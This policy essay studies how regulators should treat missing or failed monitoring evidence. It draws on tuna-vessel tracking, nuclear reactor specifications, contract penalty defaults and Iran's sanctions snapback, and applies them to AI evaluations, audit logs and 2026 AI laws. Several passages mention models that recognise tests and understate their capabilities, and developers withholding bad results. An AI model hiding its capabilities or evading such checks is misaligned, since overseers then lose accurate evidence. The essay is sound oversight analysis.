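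It is hard to tell from the published figures whether vessels obey the 30-day limit. Between January 2025 and April 2026, 58 Philippine vessels filed manual reports, each in more than four of the 16 months on average. Some may have stayed at sea well past the limit. Others may have had several short faults, or their flag state may have uploaded old positions to fill gaps in the record. The secretariat must keep a list of how long each vessel has been reporting manually, but the annual report gives only monthly totals.

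Enforcement also looks weak. Flag states investigate their own vessels, and WCPFC reports that most investigations of alleged tracking violations found no infraction. Under the current criteria, a member passes the assessment for the manual reporting rule by stating that it has adopted a binding rule and describing how it monitors its vessels. Members' average compliance score was 100% in both years that the commission evaluated the rule, but that score doesn't show that any vessel returned to port on time.

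### When a reactor loses an instrument

Each US nuclear plant has technical specifications attached to its licence. They list the equipment that must work, what operators must do if it doesn't, and how soon they must do it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes templates for these specifications.

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as pressure through several separate channels. Reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox have four channels for each quantity and shut down automatically if any two detect danger. When one channel fails, operators have one hour to put it in "bypass" or "trip", according to *Provide applicable Required Action when more than one instrumentation channel is inoperable* (1998) by TSTF, an industry task force that proposes changes to the templates.

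In bypass, the system ignores the failed channel, and two of the other three must detect danger to shut down the reactor. In trip, the system treats the failed channel as if it had detected danger, so only one other channel must detect it. The plant can run indefinitely in either condition, because the system would still work if another channel failed. If operators don't put the failed channel in bypass or trip within one hour, they have six hours to shut down the reactor.

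Tripping the channel is safer but causes more unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose each working channel has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a given month, and assume for simplicity that all false signals in a month coincide. With four working channels, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is about 0.06%. With one channel tripped, it is about 3%, or 50 times as high. An AI developer with several automated monitors would face the same choice if one of them failed.

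Westinghouse reactors have a longer deadline. TSTF's *RPS and ESFAS Test Times and Completion Times (WCAP-14333)* (2002) proposed giving operators 72 hours to trip a failed channel, and six more to shut down the reactor if they didn't. For one type of channel, the total time allowed for tripping it and reducing power rose from 12 hours to 78. A risk analysis had found that the changes would have little effect on safety. TSTF also wanted to give staff time to work carefully, because industry records showed that instrument testing and maintenance had caused many unplanned shutdowns. NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.3.1, Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2014) lists a later revision of the proposal as approved.

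NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, the 2021 template for Westinghouse plants, requires operators to start shutting down within an hour if they don't complete a required action or if the specifications don't say what to do. They must stop the chain reaction and hold the reactor hot within 7 hours, bring it to a cooler shutdown condition within 13, and reach cold shutdown within 37. They can stop partway if they fix the problem. The stages give operators time to cool the plant without straining its other systems.

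In one example from the template, reactor operators with a failed channel have a choice that tuna captains don't. They can either perform an extra check every eight hours or cut the reactor's power to half or less within eight hours. If they do neither, they must shut the reactor down. An AI developer could have a similar choice between checking more of a model's work by hand and restricting what the model does.

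### The parts of a timed rule

Both rules have five parts.

| Part | Tuna vessel | Westinghouse reactor with a failed channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two missed positions, then failed attempts to restore reporting | Operators discover the fault |
| Substitute | Manual position reports every six hours | The other channels and, for some faults, a check of the core every 12 hours |
| Deadline | 30 days | 72 hours to trip the channel |
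| End state | In port with gear stowed | Shut down within six more hours |
| Recovery test | The secretariat confirms that the unit works | Operators test the channel |

When a time limit starts matters as much as how long it is. The reactor's 72 hours start when operators discover the fault, which is reasonable only if they look for faults often. Under the template, they check most channels every 12 hours, with a 25% grace period. They should therefore find any fault that this check can reveal within 15 hours of its start, and trip the channel within 87 hours of its start.

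OpenAI took about three months to discover that it was losing audit logs. A 30-day limit that started on discovery would have let the company keep operating for another month. The same limit, counted from the last entry that someone had confirmed was complete, would have expired long before customers noticed the problem. The second version seems better for AI logs because it gives the developer a reason to check them regularly.

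### Testing the monitor before restarting

A repaired monitor may start sending data again without measuring correctly. The NRC lets operators return equipment to service solely to test it. If they find that a channel's shutdown setting has drifted too far, they must evaluate whether the channel works properly before relying on it again. They must also reset the setting to within a specified tolerance or treat the channel as failed.

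For tuna vessels, the secretariat has to confirm the repair, so the captain's word isn't enough. But receiving automatic positions shows only that the unit is transmitting. A full audit also measures the accuracy of the positions and checks for tampering. Of the 1,503 vessels reported to have fished beyond their national waters in 2025, 392 had no audit report on file since 2011. The secretariat could therefore approve a unit that regularly sends the wrong position.

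AI developers can test repaired monitors on cases with known answers. After restoring a log, a developer could create 100 harmless entries and check that all 100 arrive intact. After repairing a hacking evaluation, the developer could first run it on an older model. If a model that used to score 52 now scores 30, the repair has probably changed the test, and a low score for the new model would not be reassuring. An outside evaluator should choose some of the test cases, because the developer has an interest in declaring the repair finished.

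### How deadlines grow

A fixed deadline is sometimes too strict. If a repair needs eight days and the limit is seven, shutting down a reactor on day seven might do more harm than waiting one more day. US plants can therefore apply to use "risk-informed completion times", which extend some deadlines when a plant's risk model shows that the extra risk is acceptable.

In the example from NRC's template, operators normally have seven days to repair a failed subsystem. A risk-informed completion time can extend this to at most 30 days. Operators must recalculate the extended limit before any planned change to the plant. After an unplanned change, they must recalculate it within 12 hours or the length of the original deadline, whichever is shorter. If the new limit has already passed, they must start shutting down the plant.

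Suppose the plant may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage during the repair. If running without the subsystem adds risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant would use up this allowance in a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. The cap reduces this to 30 days. On day 10, a second fault raises the added risk to 5 in 10,000 a year. By then the plant has used 27% of its allowance, and it will use the rest five times as fast, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 15.

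Operators also have to consider common-cause failures in the calculation. They may reach the normal deadline without knowing whether the fault that disabled one subsystem also affects its backup. In that case, Cusumano (2018), in *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*, requires them either to include the higher chance of a shared failure in the calculation or to take extra measures to protect the backup. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* says a plant can't use the programme to voluntarily take every copy of a required system out of service.

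NRC accepted the programme's method in 2007 and announced a standard model for plants to adopt it in 2012. While reviewing applications, NRC staff found that the model didn't properly reflect the method's precautions and limits, and NRC suspended its approval of the model in November 2016. Cusumano sent the industry a revised draft in May 2018, and the 2021 template includes the programme as an option. Even a regulator with decades of experience with risk models had to correct its rules for extensions, which should worry anyone planning to extend AI deadlines using much less reliable estimates.

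Extensions can also become routine. The 1998 TSTF document allows operators to bypass a working module for up to eight hours while they test it, because the reliability analysis assumed that tests take eight hours on average. It warns that routinely taking longer would contradict that analysis. Frequent extensions would likewise contradict the analysis behind any deadline that assumes failures are rare. A plant that uses a 30-day extension once in ten years operates under it less than 1% of the time. If it uses four a year, that rises to 33%, even though each is within the limit.

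WCPFC's text doesn't seem to stop a vessel from getting another 30 days if its unit works for a week after a repair and then fails again. In one of NRC's examples, overlapping valve failures share a four-hour deadline that starts with the first failure, and operators can extend it only once, by up to four hours. An AI overseer could also limit the total time without a working monitor each year, much as EPA's emissions rules penalise power plants for low monitor availability.

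Whole rules can also last longer than intended. WCPFC's manual reporting rule originally applied for one year from March 2013, and the commission has since extended it five times. The latest extension keeps it in force indefinitely unless the commission decides otherwise. An indefinite extension may be fine for a rule that works, but an overseer that intends an exemption to be temporary should make it expire unless someone presents new evidence for it.

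### How long an AI evaluation lasts

An AI evaluation stays valid longer than a tuna vessel's last known position, which is out of date within hours. If the next evaluation fails to produce results, the time limit for operating without it can be the time left before the last one expires.

Suppose a test measures the longest software task that a model can usually complete, in hours of work by a human expert. The developer's best model scores L, and the developer considers a score of T dangerous. If capability doubles every d months, then after t months:

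capability = L × 2^(t ÷ d)

Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the time until the developer's best model reaches the danger threshold:

margin = d × log₂(T ÷ L)

If L is 16 hours and T is 64, capability has to double twice to reach T. With a doubling time of four months, the margin is eight months. But tests can understate capability, for example because the model recognised the test or the testers gave it poor tools. If the true value could be twice the measured one, the model may already be at 32 hours, which leaves one doubling and a margin of four months.

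METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. That estimate is too old to base a deadline on, so the table also includes shorter doubling times.

| Doubling time | Margin if the score is right | Margin if true capability is twice the score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
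| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The developer also needs time to act before the margin runs out. If the test takes a month and adding safeguards takes another, a developer with a four-month margin has to start the next test within two months.

The threshold is probably the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows exactly where danger begins. If the real threshold is 32 hours instead of 64, the margin shrinks by one doubling time, just as it does when the test understates capability by half. If both errors occur, the margin in this example is zero.

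The formula also requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as hours of work rather than a hacking score out of 100. If a model has saturated the test, the developer needs a harder one to calculate a margin.

### New models and old ones

A smooth growth curve describes how a developer's best models improve over time, but capability jumps with each new model. A developer might release nothing for five months and then finish a model that is four times as capable. The margin measured on the old model is a poor guide to the new one's, so every new model needs its own evaluation before release, however recently the old one was tested.

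A model changes much less once its developer stops training it. Its weights stay the same, so it doesn't become twice as capable every four months just because newer models do. People can still become able to do more with it, though. Engineers may give it better tools, let it work longer on each problem or train it further on a specialised task, and users may discover better ways to instruct it.

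If these improvements double the capability of a fixed model every 12 months, the margin in the same example is 24 months, or 12 if the original score was half the true value. One major change could use up much of that margin at once, so the developer should also retest the model whenever it adds powerful tools or trains the model further. The developer can't do this for a model whose weights it has published, because outsiders can make these changes without telling it. A cautious deadline for such a model would have to assume faster improvement from the start.

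### Are three to six months short enough?

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to testing new models at release. With a four-month margin, a report after three months would arrive in time, but one after six months would be two months late. Either interval could be reasonable, depending on how close the model is to the threshold.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest score at which a fixed interval is still safe. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. If the test may also have missed half of the model's capability, the threshold has to be at least 5.7 times the score. For a threshold of 64 hours, the developer can wait six months only if its best model scores about 11 hours or less. For a three-month interval, the limit is about 19 hours. A model that scores 16 hours should therefore have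 quarterly tests, while one that scores 5 hours could go longer between tests.

Nuclear plants treat a missed test more leniently than a failed instrument. If operators discover they missed a scheduled test, NRC's template lets them delay it by 24 hours or by the test's normal interval, whichever is longer. They must have good reason to expect the equipment to pass, and a delay of more than 24 hours requires a risk evaluation. For a test due every 184 days, the grace period and this delay could together leave 414 days between tests.

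A 414-day delay in making up a missed test may be acceptable for an instrument that drifts slowly. But if AI capability doubles every four months, a developer's best model would become about ten times as capable in that time. The deadline for making up a missed AI evaluation should depend on how much time the last valid one left before the model could reach the danger threshold. If that margin was four months and the next test breaks down after three, the developer has one month to repair the test, run it and add any safeguards the result requires. After that, the developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold until a valid test shows otherwise.

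## Default rules and the incentive to withhold data

A default rule applies when nobody has decided otherwise or the required evidence is missing. One example is treating a model as dangerous until a valid test shows otherwise. If an overseer writes no default rule, the default is that the developer carries on, because nobody stops it. The choice of default also affects how often data go missing, because whoever holds the data can read the rule in advance and decide whether to withhold them.

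### Penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner studied this effect in contract law in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover some event, courts usually supply the term that most parties would have agreed to. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply a "penalty default" instead, a term that one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to raise the subject before signing. It makes sense to set the penalty against the better-informed party when that party can avoid it by sharing what it knows.

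One of their main examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to foresee that loss. Under this rule, a miller who wants full compensation has to say beforehand how much a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers owed every customer full compensation, a miller with a lot at stake would keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

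Eric Posner later argued, in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), that the usual examples of penalty defaults have other explanations. Even if he is right about the courts, a regulator can adopt one on purpose.

### When hiding a result pays

The miller gets better protection by disclosing, but a developer who discloses a bad test result faces restrictions. The penalty for withholding the result therefore has to be at least as harsh as those restrictions. Otherwise, developers gain by hiding any result that the rule would treat more harshly than missing data.

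Suppose 200 models come up for release. A valid test would clear 140 of them at once, delay 40 by three months while their developers add safeguards, and delay the other 20 by nine months. Accidental faults destroy 5% of the results in each group, which affects seven of the 140, two of the 40 and one of the 20. The table assumes that every developer that would gain by hiding a result does so. A model-month is one model delayed for one month.

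| Delay when a result is missing | Who gains by hiding | Delay that risky models avoid | Needless delay from honest faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Developers facing 3 or 9 months | 180 model-months | 14 model-months |
| 6 months | Developers facing 9 months | 60 model-months | 48 model-months |
| 9 months | Nobody | 0 | 75 model-months |

The nine-month rule removes developers' reason to withhold data, but it also delays models from developers that did nothing wrong. The seven clean models account for most of the 75 model-months of delay. Developers can avoid much of this delay if they can rerun the test. If a repair takes one month and a clean result ends the delay at once, each of those seven models loses one month instead of nine. Lost logs are a harder problem because developers can't rerun last month's conversations.

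Investigators can make a milder default workable. Let M be the delay for missing data, R the delay for the true result, q the chance that someone uncovers the hiding, and F the extra delay the overseer then imposes. Hiding pays when:

M + qF < R

If M is two months, R is nine and q is 20%, the extra delay must be at least 35 months to remove the gain. A regulator may not be willing to keep a model off the market that long, and the developer may guess this. Raising the chance of detection to 70% cuts the necessary delay to ten months, which is a much more credible threat.

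### Relief for honest faults

An overseer could reduce the penalty for a developer that proves its fault was innocent. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. This rule protects honest parties, but intent is hard to prove from outside. An AI overseer could instead require the developer to show that the fault was innocent, preferably with records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's notice that the same failure hit other customers. An outside engineer could confirm a cause like the missing setting behind OpenAI's lost audit logs.

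If a developer can prove it wasn't at fault for losing its test results, in a fire for example, that is a good reason to waive a fine or an extra delay. The model still needs the safeguards that any untested model needs, because losing the results doesn't make it any safer.

Partial evidence is a better reason to relax those safeguards, because it concerns the model itself. The EPA gives power plants this kind of relief when other records show that their pollution controls were working. But a developer could lose eight bad results and offer the two good ones as partial evidence. An overseer can limit this risk by naming acceptable substitutes before anyone runs the tests.

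Penalties could also rise with repetition, say two months for the first lost result in a year, five for the second and nine for the third. A developer that runs four tests a year, each with a 5% chance of an honest fault, has only about a 1.4% chance of losing two or more results to honest faults in the same year. A second loss therefore suggests carelessness or something worse. But a developer can save its lightly penalized first loss for its worst result. Rising penalties therefore suit daily logs, where hiding any one day gains little. For a rare test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, even the first loss should carry a heavy penalty.

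### When the regulator goes dark

A penalty default does not help when the developer has filed everything on time but the regulator has no one available to read it, because the developer has nothing left to disclose. The law can instead provide for deemed approval, which lets the activity go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline, or deemed refusal, which keeps it blocked until the regulator decides.

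US share offerings have a form of deemed approval. A company selling shares to the public files a registration statement about its business and finances with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the U.S. Code's *Taking effect of registration statements and amendments thereto*, the statement normally takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC allows it. Companies usually give up this automatic date by including a "delaying amendment", which postpones effect until the SEC's staff have finished their review.

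The 2025 government shutdown stopped these reviews. Companies could still remove the delaying amendment and wait 20 days, though any later change to the statement restarted the wait. On 9 October, the SEC's staff made this route easier by letting companies launch with a price range instead of a fixed price, according to *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap* (Dunshee, 2025). Dunshee wrote it for Cooley, a law firm that worked on some of the offerings. Bloomberg Law's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings US IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025) reports that seven companies had chosen this route by 20 October.

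MapLight Therapeutics, which develops drugs for brain disorders, was the first to complete an offering this way. Its statement took effect on 25 October, and its shares began trading two days later. Navan, a travel software company, followed with a $923 million offering on 30 October. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said companies were "using the method Congress originally intended".

Investors still had several protections. The laws against fraud and misleading statements applied as usual. The SEC could issue a stop order in an emergency, and its returning staff could ask for changes even to a statement that had already taken effect, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Nasdaq, which listed MapLight and Navan, generally wouldn't list a new company that hadn't substantially completed the SEC's comment process before the shutdown, so deemed approval mainly helped companies that the SEC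 had already largely reviewed.

Other companies waited. The AI chipmaker Cerebras withdrew its offering rather than risk later objections from the SEC, according to Semafor's *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public*. More than 900 registration statements arrived during the shutdown. The 20-day clocks kept running after the SEC's staff returned, so statements without a delaying amendment still took effect automatically.

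New drugs are subject to deemed refusal. US law forbids a company to sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The rule used to be closer to the SEC's. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so thalidomide could have been sold in the US if the FDA had failed to act in that time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress made the FDA's explicit approval a requirement.

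The difference between shares and drugs seems reasonable. An investor misled by a registration statement can sue for the money, but a court can't undo a birth defect. Deemed refusal can also harm patients, who may die waiting for a good drug, though these victims are harder to identify. For AI, a small trial of a model on the developer's own servers could probably go ahead after a missed deadline, particularly if an outside evaluator had already examined the model. Publishing the model's weights is closer to selling a drug, because it can't be undone.

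Both rules also give someone a reason to prolong the blackout. Under deemed approval, developers benefit from an understaffed regulator and may lobby to keep it that way. Under deemed refusal, a government can block a company it dislikes by leaving the application unanswered, and the company has no written reasons to challenge. A court-enforceable deadline would help with the second problem, provided the court can order the regulator to decide without telling it what to decide.

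### Restrictions that return unless a vote stops them

The countries that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected a different problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. If it broke the deal, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto new sanctions, and Russia and China might well have done so. The negotiators therefore reversed what the Council would vote on. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the mechanism, known as snapback:

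1. A participant in the deal that believes another is breaking it can refer the dispute to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". A 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
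4. If the Council doesn't adopt a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

A single permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue the relief. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes this as a "reverse veto". Russia and China could no longer protect Iran by blocking a resolution, because they needed one to pass.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the existing terms if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they said Iran hadn't engaged with the offer. The threat was structured like a penalty default, but it didn't produce the information. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, as Mishra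 (2025) reported. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Countries had already argued about who could trigger the mechanism. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020. In a letter to the Council (United Nations, 2020), it argued that the Council's resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political deal couldn't remove its right to trigger snapback. Most of the Council disagreed. According to Just Security, the Council's president said the United States couldn't trigger snapback because it was no longer a participant.

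In 2025 Iran argued that the three European countries had also lost their status as participants because they had failed to deliver the economic benefits the deal promised. Russia and China supported Iran and added that the Europeans had skipped steps in the dispute process. Sedehi lends this procedural objection some support. The Council's resolution mentions only the notice and the 30 days, but the deal annexed to it sets out the earlier steps. The Europeans had started that process in 2020 without completing it, and they had once accused Iran of ignoring it. Russia also maintains that the whole resolution, including the sanctions, expired on 18 October 2025.

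The Council never settled the argument. Because the sanctions committee decides by consensus, Russia and China can stop it from adding anyone to the sanctions list or even agreeing on an agenda. The expert panel that should have reported violations never had any members, because the Council had to agree on them unanimously, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which was due to end nine days later. The sanctions remain in effect, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026), though Russia and China deny it.

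The negotiators made sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes for relief, but the expert panel that monitors compliance lapses unless the Council votes to keep it. Snapback therefore restored the sanctions but left the Council without its main source of evidence about whether anyone obeyed them. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that in June 2026 Liberia proposed interim reports by UN staff.

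An AI agreement could use a reverse veto to prevent one government from blocking a response to missing data. Suppose five governments relax their limits on a developer as long as it shares its monitoring logs. If any of them certifies that the developer has stopped sharing the logs, the limits return after 30 days unless a majority votes against it. The agreement should name the governments that can trigger this, say whether they can lose that right, and appoint someone to settle disputes within the 30 days. It should also fund the inspectors until the governments vote to dismiss them.

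Allowing any one government to act increases the risk of a mistaken notice. If each of five governments has a 5% chance of giving one in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%. A majority could stop most mistaken notices before the limits returned, but under the Security Council's version, the government that made the mistake could veto the correction.

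### Who should have to prove what

The developer should arguably bear the burden of proof because it built the system, profits from releasing it and can investigate it at the lowest cost. If it has to prove nothing, it can benefit from its own ignorance. The strongest objection is that no set of tests can prove a model safe, especially one that may recognise when it is being tested. A regulator could always ask for one more test, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The burden is therefore fair only if it is limited, for example by a published list of the tests and records the developer must provide.

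Those who would put the burden of proof on the state start from the principle that people may act unless the government has a good reason to stop them. Officials also tend to get more blame for a visible disaster than for benefits that never arrive, so they may refuse permission too often. And a power that officials can use without evidence is easy to abuse. For example, the US government's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Anthropic little to respond to.

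Developers hold most of the evidence the state would need. If missing data always count in the developer's favour, every lost log makes a restriction harder to justify. A developer could then escape oversight without lying, just by keeping poor records.

The standard of proof also matters. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and does harm of 90 if it isn't. Stopping the release is right whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the state has to show that danger is more likely than not, a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous goes ahead, at an expected loss of 30. Putting the burden on the state is much less risky if the state has to show only a 10% chance of danger.

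Lawyers separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge, and an AI rule could do the same. The developer would have to produce everything on the published list. Once the file was complete, the state would have to justify any restriction. If something was missing, the developer would have to justify continuing without it. This seems better than giving either side the whole burden, because each would mostly have to prove things it is able to find out. Someone other than the developer and the regulator would have to decide whether the file was complete, since those two could otherwise have a long dispute over it, like the Security Council's dispute over snapback.

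## What AI laws and company frameworks say about missing evidence

None of the main AI laws divides the burden of proof this neatly. They list the evidence developers must produce, and most let a regulator fine developers that don't produce it. They usually leave open whether the model can stay on the market while the evidence is missing.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on severe risks.

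A company that signs the code promises to "only proceed" with a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Read literally, this is a fail-closed rule (one that blocks an action when a check is unavailable), because a company with no evidence can't make the determination. The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The code's examples of uncertainty include tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that someone has deactivated, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But the company makes the determination and chooses the margin itself, so if one test crashes, the company can decide that the others are enough.

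The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives a report on each model but doesn't have to approve it. The company normally delivers the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release but can leave out the detailed test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

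A lack of outside evaluators doesn't stop a release either. The code normally requires outside experts to test the model, but a company can proceed without them if it starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add, so two companies in the same position could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

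The code deals better with silent failures. Before releasing a model, a company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. It must update its report if one of these conditions occurs or if something seriously undermines the validity of its tests. Writing the conditions down before release is useful because a company has less reason to explain them away when it has no customers to lose. The weakness is that the code only requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

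A company can skip the full assessment for a model that is no more capable than an earlier model it considers safe. If the earlier model loses that status, the company has six months to find another comparison or assess the newer model properly. The provision requires no restrictions during those six months. That is a long time to rely on a comparison that has already failed, though it may be tolerable for a model well behind the frontier.

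When evidence is missing, the European Commission can ask a company for documents by a set date under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. If the answers are "insufficient", *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request new safeguards, but only if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. A gap in the evidence wouldn't meet that test. The same article lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which could arguably cover a company that refuses to hand over its results.

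Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine companies for giving incomplete information as well as for breaking rules, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission, when they presented it, to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

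### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales.

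Under the law, a missing report or an inconclusive test doesn't keep a model off the market. This makes the law fail-open, meaning that an action goes ahead when the check on it is unavailable. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Outsiders would also struggle to notice a missing report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that no company's models had met the law's risk thresholds when it passed.

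In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for such models. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune (2026), that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgement to conclude that the model lacked it.

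Any law that holds companies to their own frameworks has a weakness. If a framework doesn't say what to assume when a test is missing, the company can decide after it has built the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature first passed also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's, so both laws penalise developers for failing to file a report but don't stop them from releasing the model.

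The federal arrangement is harder to assess. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company should therefore be free to release its model on day 31, even if the government hasn't finished testing. But the framework's text is secret, and it could attach some consequence to an unfinished or inconclusive test.

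In practice, the government has other ways to stop a release. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. A developer with an inconclusive test seems to have to negotiate with the government, without a default rule for what happens if they can't agree.

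### Proposals that would stop a release

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law with a much clearer answer for missing reports. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator couldn't block a release, but would be largely free to publish criticism. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

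1. The developer hasn't completed and published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

For any of the four violations, the agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could also restrict models already in use. A developer would gain little by hiding a bad result, since a missing report could bring the same ban. The third violation is especially useful because it covers a company that hires an evaluator but gives the evaluator only two days and no access to the model.

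Anthropic presents this as one option for lawmakers, along with ways to limit the agency's power. For example, the agency might have to go to court for each remedy, or it might be allowed to act only on the four violations and not on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not act just because the evidence was inconclusive. If a developer files everything on time and a well-qualified evaluator concludes that nobody can tell whether the model is safe, the developer has committed none of the four violations.

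OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, also from 2026, includes evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which controls what government agencies can buy. A company that failed the gate could presumably still sell to other customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". If Congress passed the requirements before these methods existed, no developer could produce the required evidence, and the regulator would have to waive the rules or block every developer.

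Anthropic's framework followed *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei went further and outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. The law would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

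The waiting period covers a risk that release rules don't, since a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. But waiting produces no evidence by itself. If the main evaluation breaks and takes four months to repair, a 90-day wait ends about a month before the evaluation works again. Lawmakers would need to decide whether to pause the waiting period during such repairs.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules their rivals can't afford. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made a similar point about OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53, warning that the costs could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after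 its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often couldn't.

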